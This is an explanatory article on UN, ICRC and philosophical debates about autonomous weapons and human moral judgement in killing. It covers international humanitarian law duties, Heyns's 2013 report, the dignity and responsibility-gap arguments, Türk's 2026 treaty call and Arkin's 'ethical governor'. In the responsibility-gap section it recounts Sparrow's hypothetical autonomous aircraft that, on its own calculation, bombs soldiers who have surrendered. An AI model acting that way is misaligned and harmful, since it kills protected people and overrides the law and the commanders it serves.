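# The United Nations, autonomous weapons and human moral judgement in decisions to kill

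## Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and what the law asks of the person who attacks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Since 2013, United Nations officials and bodies have warned that machines should not decide whom to kill, and since 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states for a treaty by 2026. No such treaty exists yet. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two more years to work out an instrument but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

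Armed forces also use decision-support systems, software that collects, ranks or recommends information, targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides whether to attack. The dispute over both technologies is mainly about moral judgement, which means weighing the reasons for and against killing in a particular situation and being answerable for the result. People disagree about what that judgement adds to an attack, whether a machine could supply it, and whether someone who approves a machine's recommendation is still exercising it.

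### How the two kinds of system work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), describes how an autonomous weapon works. Sensors measure physical signals such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of, for example, a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not know which object or person it will hit, or exactly when and where. Government negotiators in Geneva have drafted a similar definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

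This definition includes weapons that need no artificial intelligence, such as landmines, which count because the victim sets them off, and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. It excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target. According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can intervene. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are loosening these limits.

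Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system cannot itself attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute write that such software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, including whom or what to attack. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

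### The steps of a strike

A hypothetical case shows where each system fits. A commander's soldiers have come under mortar fire on a supply road. A phone signal and drone footage suggest that the fighter directing the fire is on the top floor of an apartment building. Some residents have fled, but nobody knows how many are still inside.

| Step | At the building | A decision-support system can | An autonomous weapon |
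|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts notice the signal and the footage | Search thousands of calls and images and flag this building | Scans its area after activation |
| Identify | Someone concludes that the man is the mortar spotter | Compare his movements with those of known fighters | Compares sensor readings with its target profile |
| Select | Staff put him ahead of other possible targets | Rank the targets | Picks whatever matches the profile |
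| Decide | The commander approves or refuses the attack | Recommend a munition and estimate the damage | Has no such step: the commander decided in general terms at activation |
| Engage | A crew fires | Pass coordinates to the crew | Fires |
| Assess | Analysts work out whom the strike killed | Compare images from before and after | Leaves this to others |

Armed forces divide the targeting process differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, drawing up targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems are used in the last three, and they think the use of these systems in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. The phases also overlap and repeat. For example, a commander may ask analysts to look at the building again just before the crew fires.

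### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to firing at it. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the particular attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but the person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or is in a position to stop it.

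One system can occupy more than one of these positions. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system also engages the target independently. The missile and radar are the same in both modes, so the human's position depends on the setting and on the rules of engagement and orders that govern it.

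Time pressure can also reduce human control, even if the system's settings stay the same. An operator on the loop who has two seconds to veto a strike is close to being out of the loop. Something similar can happen with decision-support systems. The legal scholar Renato Wolf writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that such a system keeps a human in the loop by definition, because the operator makes the final decision. That is true of the formal procedure, but the software might send a commander forty buildings an hour, each with a recommendation to strike. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed, together with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), can turn the operator into a passive approver and the advisory tool into an autonomous weapon in practice. Campaigners have this problem in mind when they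 ask for "meaningful human control", meaning control that is informed, timely and able to change the outcome.

### The three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). The Protocol had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. All three states are still bound by the duties, since the ICRC also lists them as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

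Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. The fighter at the radio is a lawful target unless he is surrendering, or wounded and defenceless. The building's status is harder to judge. An apartment block is a civilian object, and under Article 52(2) it becomes a military objective only while its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the spotter left ten minutes ago, the building may be a civilian object again.

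Software might report an 80 per cent match between the man on the top floor and the known spotter. A better camera could improve that measurement, but deciding whether 80 per cent is enough requires a legal assessment. The Protocol sets no percentage, but Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a home is not in military use.

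The proportionality rule (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Part of applying this rule is arithmetic. Suppose the commander's staff estimate a 50 per cent chance that the building is otherwise empty, a 30 per cent chance that two residents are inside, and a 20 per cent chance that a family of eight is inside. If the attack would kill everyone in the building, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.2.

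The expected military advantage is a supply road free of accurate mortar fire for perhaps two days. No common unit measures both that and 2.2 expected civilian deaths. Converting the advantage into soldiers' lives saved does not solve the problem, because the law gives no rate of exchange between soldiers and civilians, and soldiers' lives are only part of the advantage. The average also does not show the one-in-five chance of killing eight members of a family, which many people would think decisive. Some armed forces require approval from a higher rank when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number, but falling below that number does not make a strike proportionate.

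So "excessive" calls for moral judgement, even though it appears in a legal rule. The legal part of the assessment determines what the commander must compare. The ICRC counts foreseeable indirect harm, so if the basement holds the pump that supplies the street with water, the commander has to include the people who will go without. Speculative military advantages do not count. Several states, including the United Kingdom and France, hold that the advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole, so the strike on the spotter could count as part of an operation to reopen the road. Defining the attack more broadly allows a commander to justify more civilian harm, which is why the ICRC insists that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits.

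The rule on precautions (Article 57) requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. At the building, this could mean watching for another hour, using a smaller munition, or waiting for the man to come out. It might also mean striking the mortar instead, if that gives a similar advantage and endangers fewer people (Article 57(3)). Each option has drawbacks. A warning would probably let the spotter escape, and the mortar may kill soldiers on the road during another hour of watching. How much risk the commander should accept for his own troops to spare civilians is again a moral question. The law permits a strike that passes all three tests, but the commander may still decide that it would be wrong.

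Suppose the commander instead uses an autonomous weapon, a small munition that circles above the street for two hours and dives at anyone whose outline resembles a man carrying a mortar tube. He activates it at noon. At half past one, a plumber walks out of the building with a length of pipe on his shoulder. The ICRC considers each strike an attack that began at noon, so the commander had to satisfy himself then that every strike the weapon might make before two o'clock would be lawful. This may be possible for warships or tanks, which remain military objectives from one hour to the next, but a person can become protected within seconds by dropping a weapon or falling wounded. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it asks states to ban weapons designed or used to target people.

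Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, so a future machine that performed it as well as a person, or better, would satisfy the rules. Article 57(2) weakens part of this argument, because it places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine cannot owe a legal duty. But it does not specify how much of the analysis those people may hand over. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, and it added in a 2025 submission to the Secretary-General that well-designed decision-support systems may help to reduce civilian harm. Software that estimated from phone signals how many residents remained in the building would help in this way. The lawyers and the ICRC disagree mainly over "excessive" and "doubt", which the ICRC regards as matters of context and value that no formula can fully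 express.

### The Martens clause

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens, applies to situations that no treaty covers, such as the use of a new weapon. Diplomats included it in the Hague Convention of 1899, and Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I repeats it. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". A state therefore cannot argue that a weapon is lawful simply because nobody has yet prohibited it.

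How much further the clause goes is disputed. On a strong reading, widespread moral revulsion can make a weapon unlawful by itself. On a weaker one, the clause is a reminder that custom still applies and a guide to interpreting existing rules. According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC meeting considered whether giving machines power over life and death is compatible with humanity and public conscience. The main arguments against were the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. On the strong reading, those arguments could count against the circling munition even if it never hit a civilian. But the clause offers no method for finding out what the public conscience dictates, and governments can disagree about that indefinitely, which is one reason opponents of autonomous weapons want a treaty that names these weapons.

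### What the UN bodies can do

The Secretary-General can speak publicly, report to states and press them to negotiate. He has no vote and cannot make law. Guterres asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026, but they had no legal obligation to meet that target.

The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can pass resolutions by majority, request reports and open treaty negotiations. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind states, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records that 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. The resolution set up informal consultations but did not open negotiations, which the United States and a few other states opposed. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament,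 backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The Human Rights Council consists of 47 states that the General Assembly elects. It can appoint independent experts, debate their reports, launch investigations and recommend new human rights law to the Assembly. It cannot prohibit a weapon or compel a government to follow its experts' advice. It exerts influence by bringing subjects to governments' attention, as it did with autonomous weapons in 2013.

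The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose parties can add binding protocols on particular weapons. They have done so for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and they adopted the laser protocol before any army had used such lasers in battle. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. Its review conferences offer the best chance to change course but take place only every five years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty at the November 2026 conference. Anews reports that the experts will develop an instrument during 2027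 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

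## The 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and the arguments from dignity and responsibility

States first discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The Human Rights Council was discussing a report by Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Council appoints. Heyns's predecessor had written about armed robots in 2010 and asked the UN to convene a group of experts. Heyns repeated that request and added a stronger one.

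Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and defined them much as negotiators do today. He wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his own list of systems in use includes two that fit his definition. The Phalanx gun automatically engages missiles and aircraft that threaten American warships, and Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radars. He also listed Samsung's guard robots on the border between the two Koreas, which soldiers operated but which had an "automatic mode". He seems to have been worried about machines that pick out people, like these robots in automatic mode.

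### The grounds of concern

Heyns began with the decision to go to war. People hesitate to fight because they are afraid of dying, of losing relatives and of having to kill. A government that can send machines faces much less of this reluctance on its own side, so it may fight more often. Some critics had replied that the same objection would apply to smart bombs and anything else that keeps soldiers safer. Heyns answered that lowering a soldier's risk is different in kind from removing it, and that when one side risks only money, "one-sided killing" may be a better name than war. He added that even if each war killed fewer people, more wars could still cause more deaths overall.

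Heyns argued that a robot in battle would have difficulty recognising that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, or distinguishing a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Judging proportionality would be harder still, because lawyers explain it with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". Outside war, human rights law sets stricter limits on force, and he doubted that robots could meet them. He also feared that governments would use robots against demonstrators, since a robot does not question its orders.

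Heyns also raised two objections in his UN report that much better sensors would not resolve. It might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful killing by a machine, and it may be "inherently wrong" to let a machine decide whom to kill, however well it does so. Philosophers were already debating both objections.

### What Heyns conceded, and the pause he asked for

Heyns conceded several points to the defenders of autonomous weapons. Robots do not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. They do not rape, and they would not torture anyone unless somebody programmed them to. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. It could also record everything it did, which soldiers rarely do. Heyns accepted that if engineers could make robots follow the law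 better than soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups say that armies with smart bombs should use them instead of cruder ones.

Heyns accepted that autonomous weapons might sometimes be lawful. A machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal requirements, but in a city full of fighters without uniforms it probably would not. He put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons and said that the proof would have to be considerable.

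Heyns asked the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. The list leaves out research and development, although Heyns knew that arms treaties sometimes restrict them. He noted in the report that the freedom of scientific study is a strong reason against regulating research, and that the same robot could be used to clear bombs or carry a gun. The wording of his press release, which Lawfare reprinted, was less careful and included a call for a pause in "development and deployment". Article 36 likewise described a moratorium on development.

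Heyns thought a pause was urgent because nobody knows enough about a new technology's risks to write good rules until it exists, and by then the people who profit from it resist them. He wanted a panel of lawyers, engineers, soldiers and philosophers to report within a year. He pointed to a precedent in a November 2012 directive from the United States Department of Defense, which required special approval for developing and fielding such weapons, and praised it as a form of moratorium.

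"War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," Heyns told the Council when he presented the report, as quoted in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He argued that because taking a life deserves at least some deliberation, everyone should pause before deciding to let machines take lives.

### The dignity argument

The dignity argument, as it is now called, comes from the idea that every killing deserves deliberation. Heyns did not rely on the word "dignity" in the 2013 report, but he argued explicitly from a right to dignity in a later article (Heyns 2017). There he distinguished "can they do it?" from "should they do it?", and dignity belongs to the second question.

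The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a legal version of the case in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), and the ICRC examined it in a 2018 paper on ethics for the government experts in Geneva. The three differ in emphasis, but their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before one person kills another, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows him to kill, somebody must weigh the reasons for and against that death and accept responsibility for it.
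2. Only a moral agent can do this, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and understand what a death costs.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a moral agent.
4. The person who activates the weapon does not do the weighing either, because he does not know whom it will attack.
5. So when the weapon picks out a man and kills him, nobody has weighed his death. He has died as an object that matched a profile, and this wrongs him even if he was a lawful target.

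According to Heyns, Asaro argued that existing law already demands human deliberation, because IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On this argument, a killing decided by a machine is arbitrary and violates the right to life. Heyns supported this with a comparison to courts. A machine may judge whether a tennis ball was out, but no legal system lets a machine try a defendant, and courts are reluctant even to try a defendant who is absent. The ICRC put most weight on human agency. It held that how people die in war matters as well as how many die, and that this includes the process by which someone decides to kill them.

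Human Rights Watch wrote, in a report that Common Dreams quoted, that the objection from dignity would remain even if the weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". This separates the objection from everything Heyns wrote about sensors, and it is why he called the question "overriding". He wrote that if it is wrong for a machine to decide, no level of technical competence can justify the weapon.

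A commander watching drone footage of the mortar spotter in the apartment building might see that he is about fifteen, or that he has put down the radio and is weeping. The commander could then call off the strike even if the law still permitted it. With the munition that circles above the street for two hours, nobody can make that choice about that man. Heyns thought this loss important. Human soldiers can be depraved, he wrote, but they can also show "some measure of grace and compassion", and a machine built to meet the legal minimum will never do better than that.

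He also offered a weaker, historical argument. The leaders who had made the central decisions in two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and Heyns suggested that the long absence of another global war is partly due to the insistence on human responsibility for killing. That may be true, but many historians would mention nuclear weapons first. The example also concerns governments' responsibility for starting wars, which they would still have if they fought with robots.

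### Missiles, indifferent soldiers and the victim's preference

One objection to the argument from dignity is that missiles do not deliberate either. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in a 2016 essay on whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity, thought that their opponents had inflated the word. He argued that it makes no difference to the person under the bomb whether the aircraft had a pilot. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who has herself criticised these weapons, examined several meanings of "dignity" in a 2019 paper. She concluded that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and she advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

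The usual reply is that with a missile the deliberation happens before the launch. The commander who fires at the top floor knows that he is about to kill the man with the radio and has decided that this is justified. This reply works less well for an artillery barrage on a wood where enemy soldiers may be hiding, since the gunners know nothing about the individuals they kill and may never find out whether they killed anyone. It works even less well for a landmine, which may kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. Heyns accepted that the argument counts against landmines and, citing Asaro, wrote that the delegation of killing was among the reasons for banning them. Applied consistently, though, the argument would also count against a lot of ordinary artillery fire, which few governments would give up.

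The comparison also shows a weakness in the claim that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not weigh the deaths, because how much that person knows can vary. Suppose an officer has watched a trench all morning, counted six enemy soldiers in it, and releases a munition that can attack only inside that trench and only for the next three minutes. He knows about as much about the people he is killing as an artillery officer does, and probably more. The dignity argument has much less force against him than against someone who lets the same munition operate over a town for a day.

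Soldiers who kill with indifference are another difficulty for the argument from dignity. In his memoir *Good-Bye to All That* (1929), the poet Robert Graves recalls seeing a German soldier in the bath through a telescopic sight during the First World War. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Graves hesitated, as defenders of human judgement hope a soldier will, but as far as the story goes, the sergeant did not. It is hard to say that the sergeant respected the man's dignity and that a machine would have violated it.

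Defenders answer that the sergeant could have thought about the killing and had a duty to. If he killed carelessly or with pleasure, others can blame him, whereas a machine has no such duty to breach. This is a fair answer, but it changes the argument. The complaint is now that the victim died under an arrangement in which nobody owed him respect, rather than that he received less of it, since he may have received none either way. This claim is weaker, and it depends heavily on somebody being answerable for the death.

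The argument from dignity also seems to conflict with what the victims themselves would want. Suppose an army has to fight through a town of 1,000 civilians. Its infantry would kill 20 of them by mistake, and autonomous weapons would kill 8. A resident who does not know where the fighting will happen would have a 2 per cent risk of death if the army sends infantry and a 0.8 per cent risk if it sends the weapons. It would be strange for her to ask for the infantry for the sake of her dignity.

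Heyns's other arguments supply part of a reply. If machines make war so easy that the government fights three such battles instead of one, 24 civilians die instead of 20. The example also leaves out the option of giving the infantry the machines' sensors and having a person approve each target. If that arrangement killed 9 people, keeping the human decision would mean one additional death rather than twelve, provided that the person really decides, which is also disputed in the case of advisory software. And the resident cannot speak for the enemy fighters, whom the weapon kills on purpose and whom Heyns's question expressly included.

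None of this shows that dignity overrides every other consideration. If leaving the decision to humans really meant 20 deaths instead of 8, somebody would have to explain to the families of the other 12 why a human decision mattered more than their relatives' lives. The argument is much easier to defend if it claims only that killing without human deliberation is a serious wrong, which saving enough lives could outweigh. This version also fits Heyns's demand that those who want the weapons prove their case.

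Heyns also gave some weight to revulsion, citing the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow's description of such killing as treating people like "vermin". Revulsion is poor evidence that a weapon is wrong, because it can fade as people get used to the weapon. Sparrow later made better use of it in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he argued that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. If most people regard death by robot as degrading, that attitude may help to make it degrading.

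### The responsibility gap

Sparrow is better known for an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007). It argued that autonomous weapons create what philosophers now call a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so not through a malfunction but for reasons of its own, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many troops. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom they could charge when the aircraft made the decision.

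The programmers are the obvious people to blame, but if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong people, the army took that risk when it used it. And if the system learns from experience, it will come to act in ways that its programmers did not intend and could not predict. Sparrow thought that blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

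The commander who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Armies already hold officers responsible for weapons that sometimes miss, and one could extend this practice to autonomous weapons. Sparrow objected that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's order determines what it does, and that past some point the commander would be punished for a decision he did not make.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that holding someone responsible makes sense only if it makes sense to punish him, and punishment makes no sense for a thing that cannot suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer and be held responsible for its acts, armies would gain little by sending it to die in place of a soldier. Sparrow compared machines between these two kinds to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what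 they do. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

Heyns treated this as a legal problem and considered a longer list of people who might be held responsible, including manufacturers, sellers and political leaders. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime when he knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it and failed to prevent or punish it. That rule is hard to apply to a robot, because the commander may not understand the programming well enough to foresee what the robot will do. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult. So many people build a robot that perhaps none of them understands the whole, and the victim's family would have to bring the case in a foreign country, often without money. Human Rights Watch (2025) still argues that courts would struggle to convict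 operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. Heyns wrote that if no one can be held responsible, the weapon should be considered "unethical and unlawful".

#### Answering for a risk

The strongest reply is that the commander chose to use the weapon, in that place and for that long, even though he did not choose the victim. Suppose that in tests the circling munition mistook a pipe or a ladder for a mortar tube once in every 50 attacks, and the commander knows this when he releases it above a street where people live. If it kills the plumber, the commander is answerable for having accepted that risk, much as a haulage boss is answerable when a lorry he sent out with bad brakes hits a pedestrian. If the manufacturer hid the test results, most of the blame moves to the manufacturer. The ICRC's view that each strike belongs to an attack that began at activation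 also supports holding the commander responsible.

Sparrow's argument does not really address this case, because he was writing about a machine whose choices are in some sense its own. Heyns says that "autonomy" in a robot does not mean anything like free will or moral agency. A weapon that compares shapes with a profile makes no such choices, and testing can measure its errors. The responsibility gap is therefore much narrower for the weapons that armies have today than for the aircraft in Sparrow's example. It would be wider for weapons that keep learning after an army has tested them.

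War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who merely took a foolish risk might deserve blame and still escape conviction. Legislators could change that, and Heyns suggested amending the rules on command responsibility. He also suggested that armies name the responsible person in advance, install recorders and review the footage after every death, and that lawyers put more weight on the responsibility of states. Sparrow's worry about fairness applies to naming someone in advance, because a junior officer could be made formally responsible for whatever the machine does without gaining any more control over it.

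#### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Suppose the manufacturer tested the munition honestly and found one error in 100,000 attacks, the commander used it on an empty road, and the one error happened there. Everyone behaved well, so nobody is to blame. The same already happens with other weapons. When a hidden fault sends a missile into a farmhouse and an inquiry finds no negligence, nobody concludes that missiles are immoral. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued along these lines in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They held that the important question is whether a weapon distributes the risk of death fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths they cause.

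An opponent can say that an aircraft that decides to kill prisoners is different from a missile with a broken fin, and this seems right for Sparrow's aircraft. Heyns's worry about deterrence is more practical. People take more care when they expect to answer for wrongful deaths. If armies learn that "the software did it" ends an inquiry, they will buy software that is difficult to investigate. This is a good reason to insist on records, tests and named commanders, but it does not show that every autonomous weapon is wrong. Heyns's list of remedies suggests that he thought governments might close at least part of the gap in responsibility, but he offered no remedy for the objection that a machine should not decide at all.

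### From the 2013 report to Volker Türk's statement

States did not adopt the moratoria. They moved the subject to the CCW, where they first met on it in May 2014, and Heyns followed them there. His next report to the Council was mostly about police use of force. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots noted that the report contained only a brief reference to autonomous weapons and a recommendation that the Council "engage with the work done by the disarmament structures".

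The Council returned to the subject in 2022, when it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The study, for the Council's 60th session in 2025, is much broader than Heyns's report. It covers security forces as well as armies, and technologies that are not weapons, including some from neuroscience. People who sent in evidence had worried about domestic use. In its submission, *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (2023), the Australian Human Rights Commission said it expected autonomous weapons to be used in policing, border control and prisons.

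By 2026 the most prominent UN official on the human rights side of the debate was Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights. In June he told the Council that states must change the law "to require human control and ensure accountability", according to The Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’: UN*. He issued a longer statement on 13 November, three days before the CCW conference opened in Geneva.

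Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes Türk making most of Heyns's case. Türk said that no machine should ever hold the power of life and death over a person. He made the argument from dignity, that machines cannot understand the value of a human life, and the argument from responsibility, that objects cannot answer for what goes wrong. He also repeated Heyns's warning that rules become harder to make the longer governments wait.

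Heyns had written that it would be difficult for robots to meet the stricter rules that apply outside war. Türk went further, according to the fullest account of his statement, in Blick's *Volker Türk*. He held that any use of force by an autonomous weapon in police work would be unlawful, because a machine cannot continually judge whether force is still necessary and whether something less harmful would do. He also expected armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain weapons that target people unless states ban them.

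Heyns wanted a pause while experts studied the question, but Türk asked for a treaty with two bans. The first would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and the second would cover systems whose workings and effects humans cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control, as reported in News' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had asked for nearly the same bans in August, as described in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

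The bans correspond fairly well, though not exactly, to the two philosophical arguments. If it wrongs a person to die as a match for a profile, states should not let machines search for people. If nobody can answer for a weapon that nobody understands, states should not use it. But a weapon that attacks tanks does not obviously "target people", yet it kills the crew, and nobody has weighed their deaths any more than the spotter's. The dignity argument gives no reason to treat the crew differently from the spotter. IHL gives a better reason, which is that a person can become protected much more suddenly than a tank. The scope of the second ban depends heavily on the word "fully". Nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will strike, so a literal reading would prohibit almost all of them, including the guns that protect ships.

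As these outlets reported it, Türk's statement does not include Heyns's concessions that robots could hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and that there may be a duty to use a machine that obeys the law better than people do. Türk also said flatly that machines cannot make the complex judgements that international law requires. Heyns was more cautious, writing in 2013 that it "remains to be seen" how far programmers could turn ideas such as common sense and good faith into code. He cited the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed a way to try.

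## Ronald Arkin's proposal to program ethical limits into weapons

Arkin ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2006 he asked the US Army to fund research on armed robots that would obey the laws of war, and it gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He set out the design in a technical report in 2007 and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His hypothesis, he told *The New York Times*, was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He tested a prototype in a simulator but did not claim to have built such a robot. He called his first steps "very preliminary" in a passage of the 2007 report that Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reprinted.

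### How the ethical governor works

Arkin named the central component, the "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Another part of the robot's software finds targets and issues commands to fire. The governor sits between that software and the weapon, and passes on or blocks each command. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), who built the prototype, compare it to a compulsory second opinion before each attack.

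Before a mission, people write constraints into the robot's memory. Some are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, an army's orders about when its forces may shoot. Others are obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on that mission. Each constraint contains a plain-language explanation and a logical formula. For cultural sites the formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and if both conditions are true, the governor blocks the shot.

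During the mission, the robot turns sensor readings and outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where the robot may attack. It also assigns a certainty, λ, to its identification of the target. People set the minimum certainty, τ, in advance. The robot may fire only if λ reaches τ, every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The obligation requirement makes the governor stricter than the law in one respect, since the law permits attacks on enemy fighters but does not require them.

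The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which to release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, calculates the expected deaths and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it does not fire. A table sets the harm allowed for each level of importance, on a scale of 1 to 5. Importance 1 allows no civilian harm, 2 allows "low" harm, 3 and 4 allow "medium" harm, and 5 allows "high" harm. Arkin and his colleagues say they invented these values for the demonstration.

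Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in two simulated scenes. The first was based on a decision by American forces in 2006 not to bomb a Taliban funeral. A drone found enemy soldiers in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The software found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, but it estimated that the people in the taxi might still be killed.

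#### Learning from errors

The robot also has an "ethical adaptor", which reduces its firepower after mistakes. It keeps a running total that Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call "guilt" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, although they add that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, guilt rises by *a*(β − θ). β is the sum of the deaths and damage, each multiplied by a weight the designer chose, plus an amount from the operators. θ is a threshold for that robot, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink as the mission becomes more important. As guilt rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first, and above a maximum it loses all of them until people review the mission.

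Suppose each attack unexpectedly kills two civilians, the designer gave each death a weight of 30, nothing else counts, and θ is 10. On a mission of moderate importance, for which the prototype set *a* at 0.75, each attack adds 0.75 × (60 − 10) = 37.5. With a maximum of 100, the robot loses its last weapon after the third attack. If *a* is 0.25 because the mission is more important, each attack adds 12.5 and the robot can keep firing until the ninth. Whoever sets *a* is therefore deciding whether the mission justifies six more such attacks.

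The comparison adds no guilt for deaths that the software predicted correctly. If the bomb kills the people in the taxi as expected, the robot's guilt does not increase unless a person criticises the attack. That makes sense for a mechanism that corrects bad estimates, but a soldier might well feel something about those deaths too.

#### Assigning responsibility

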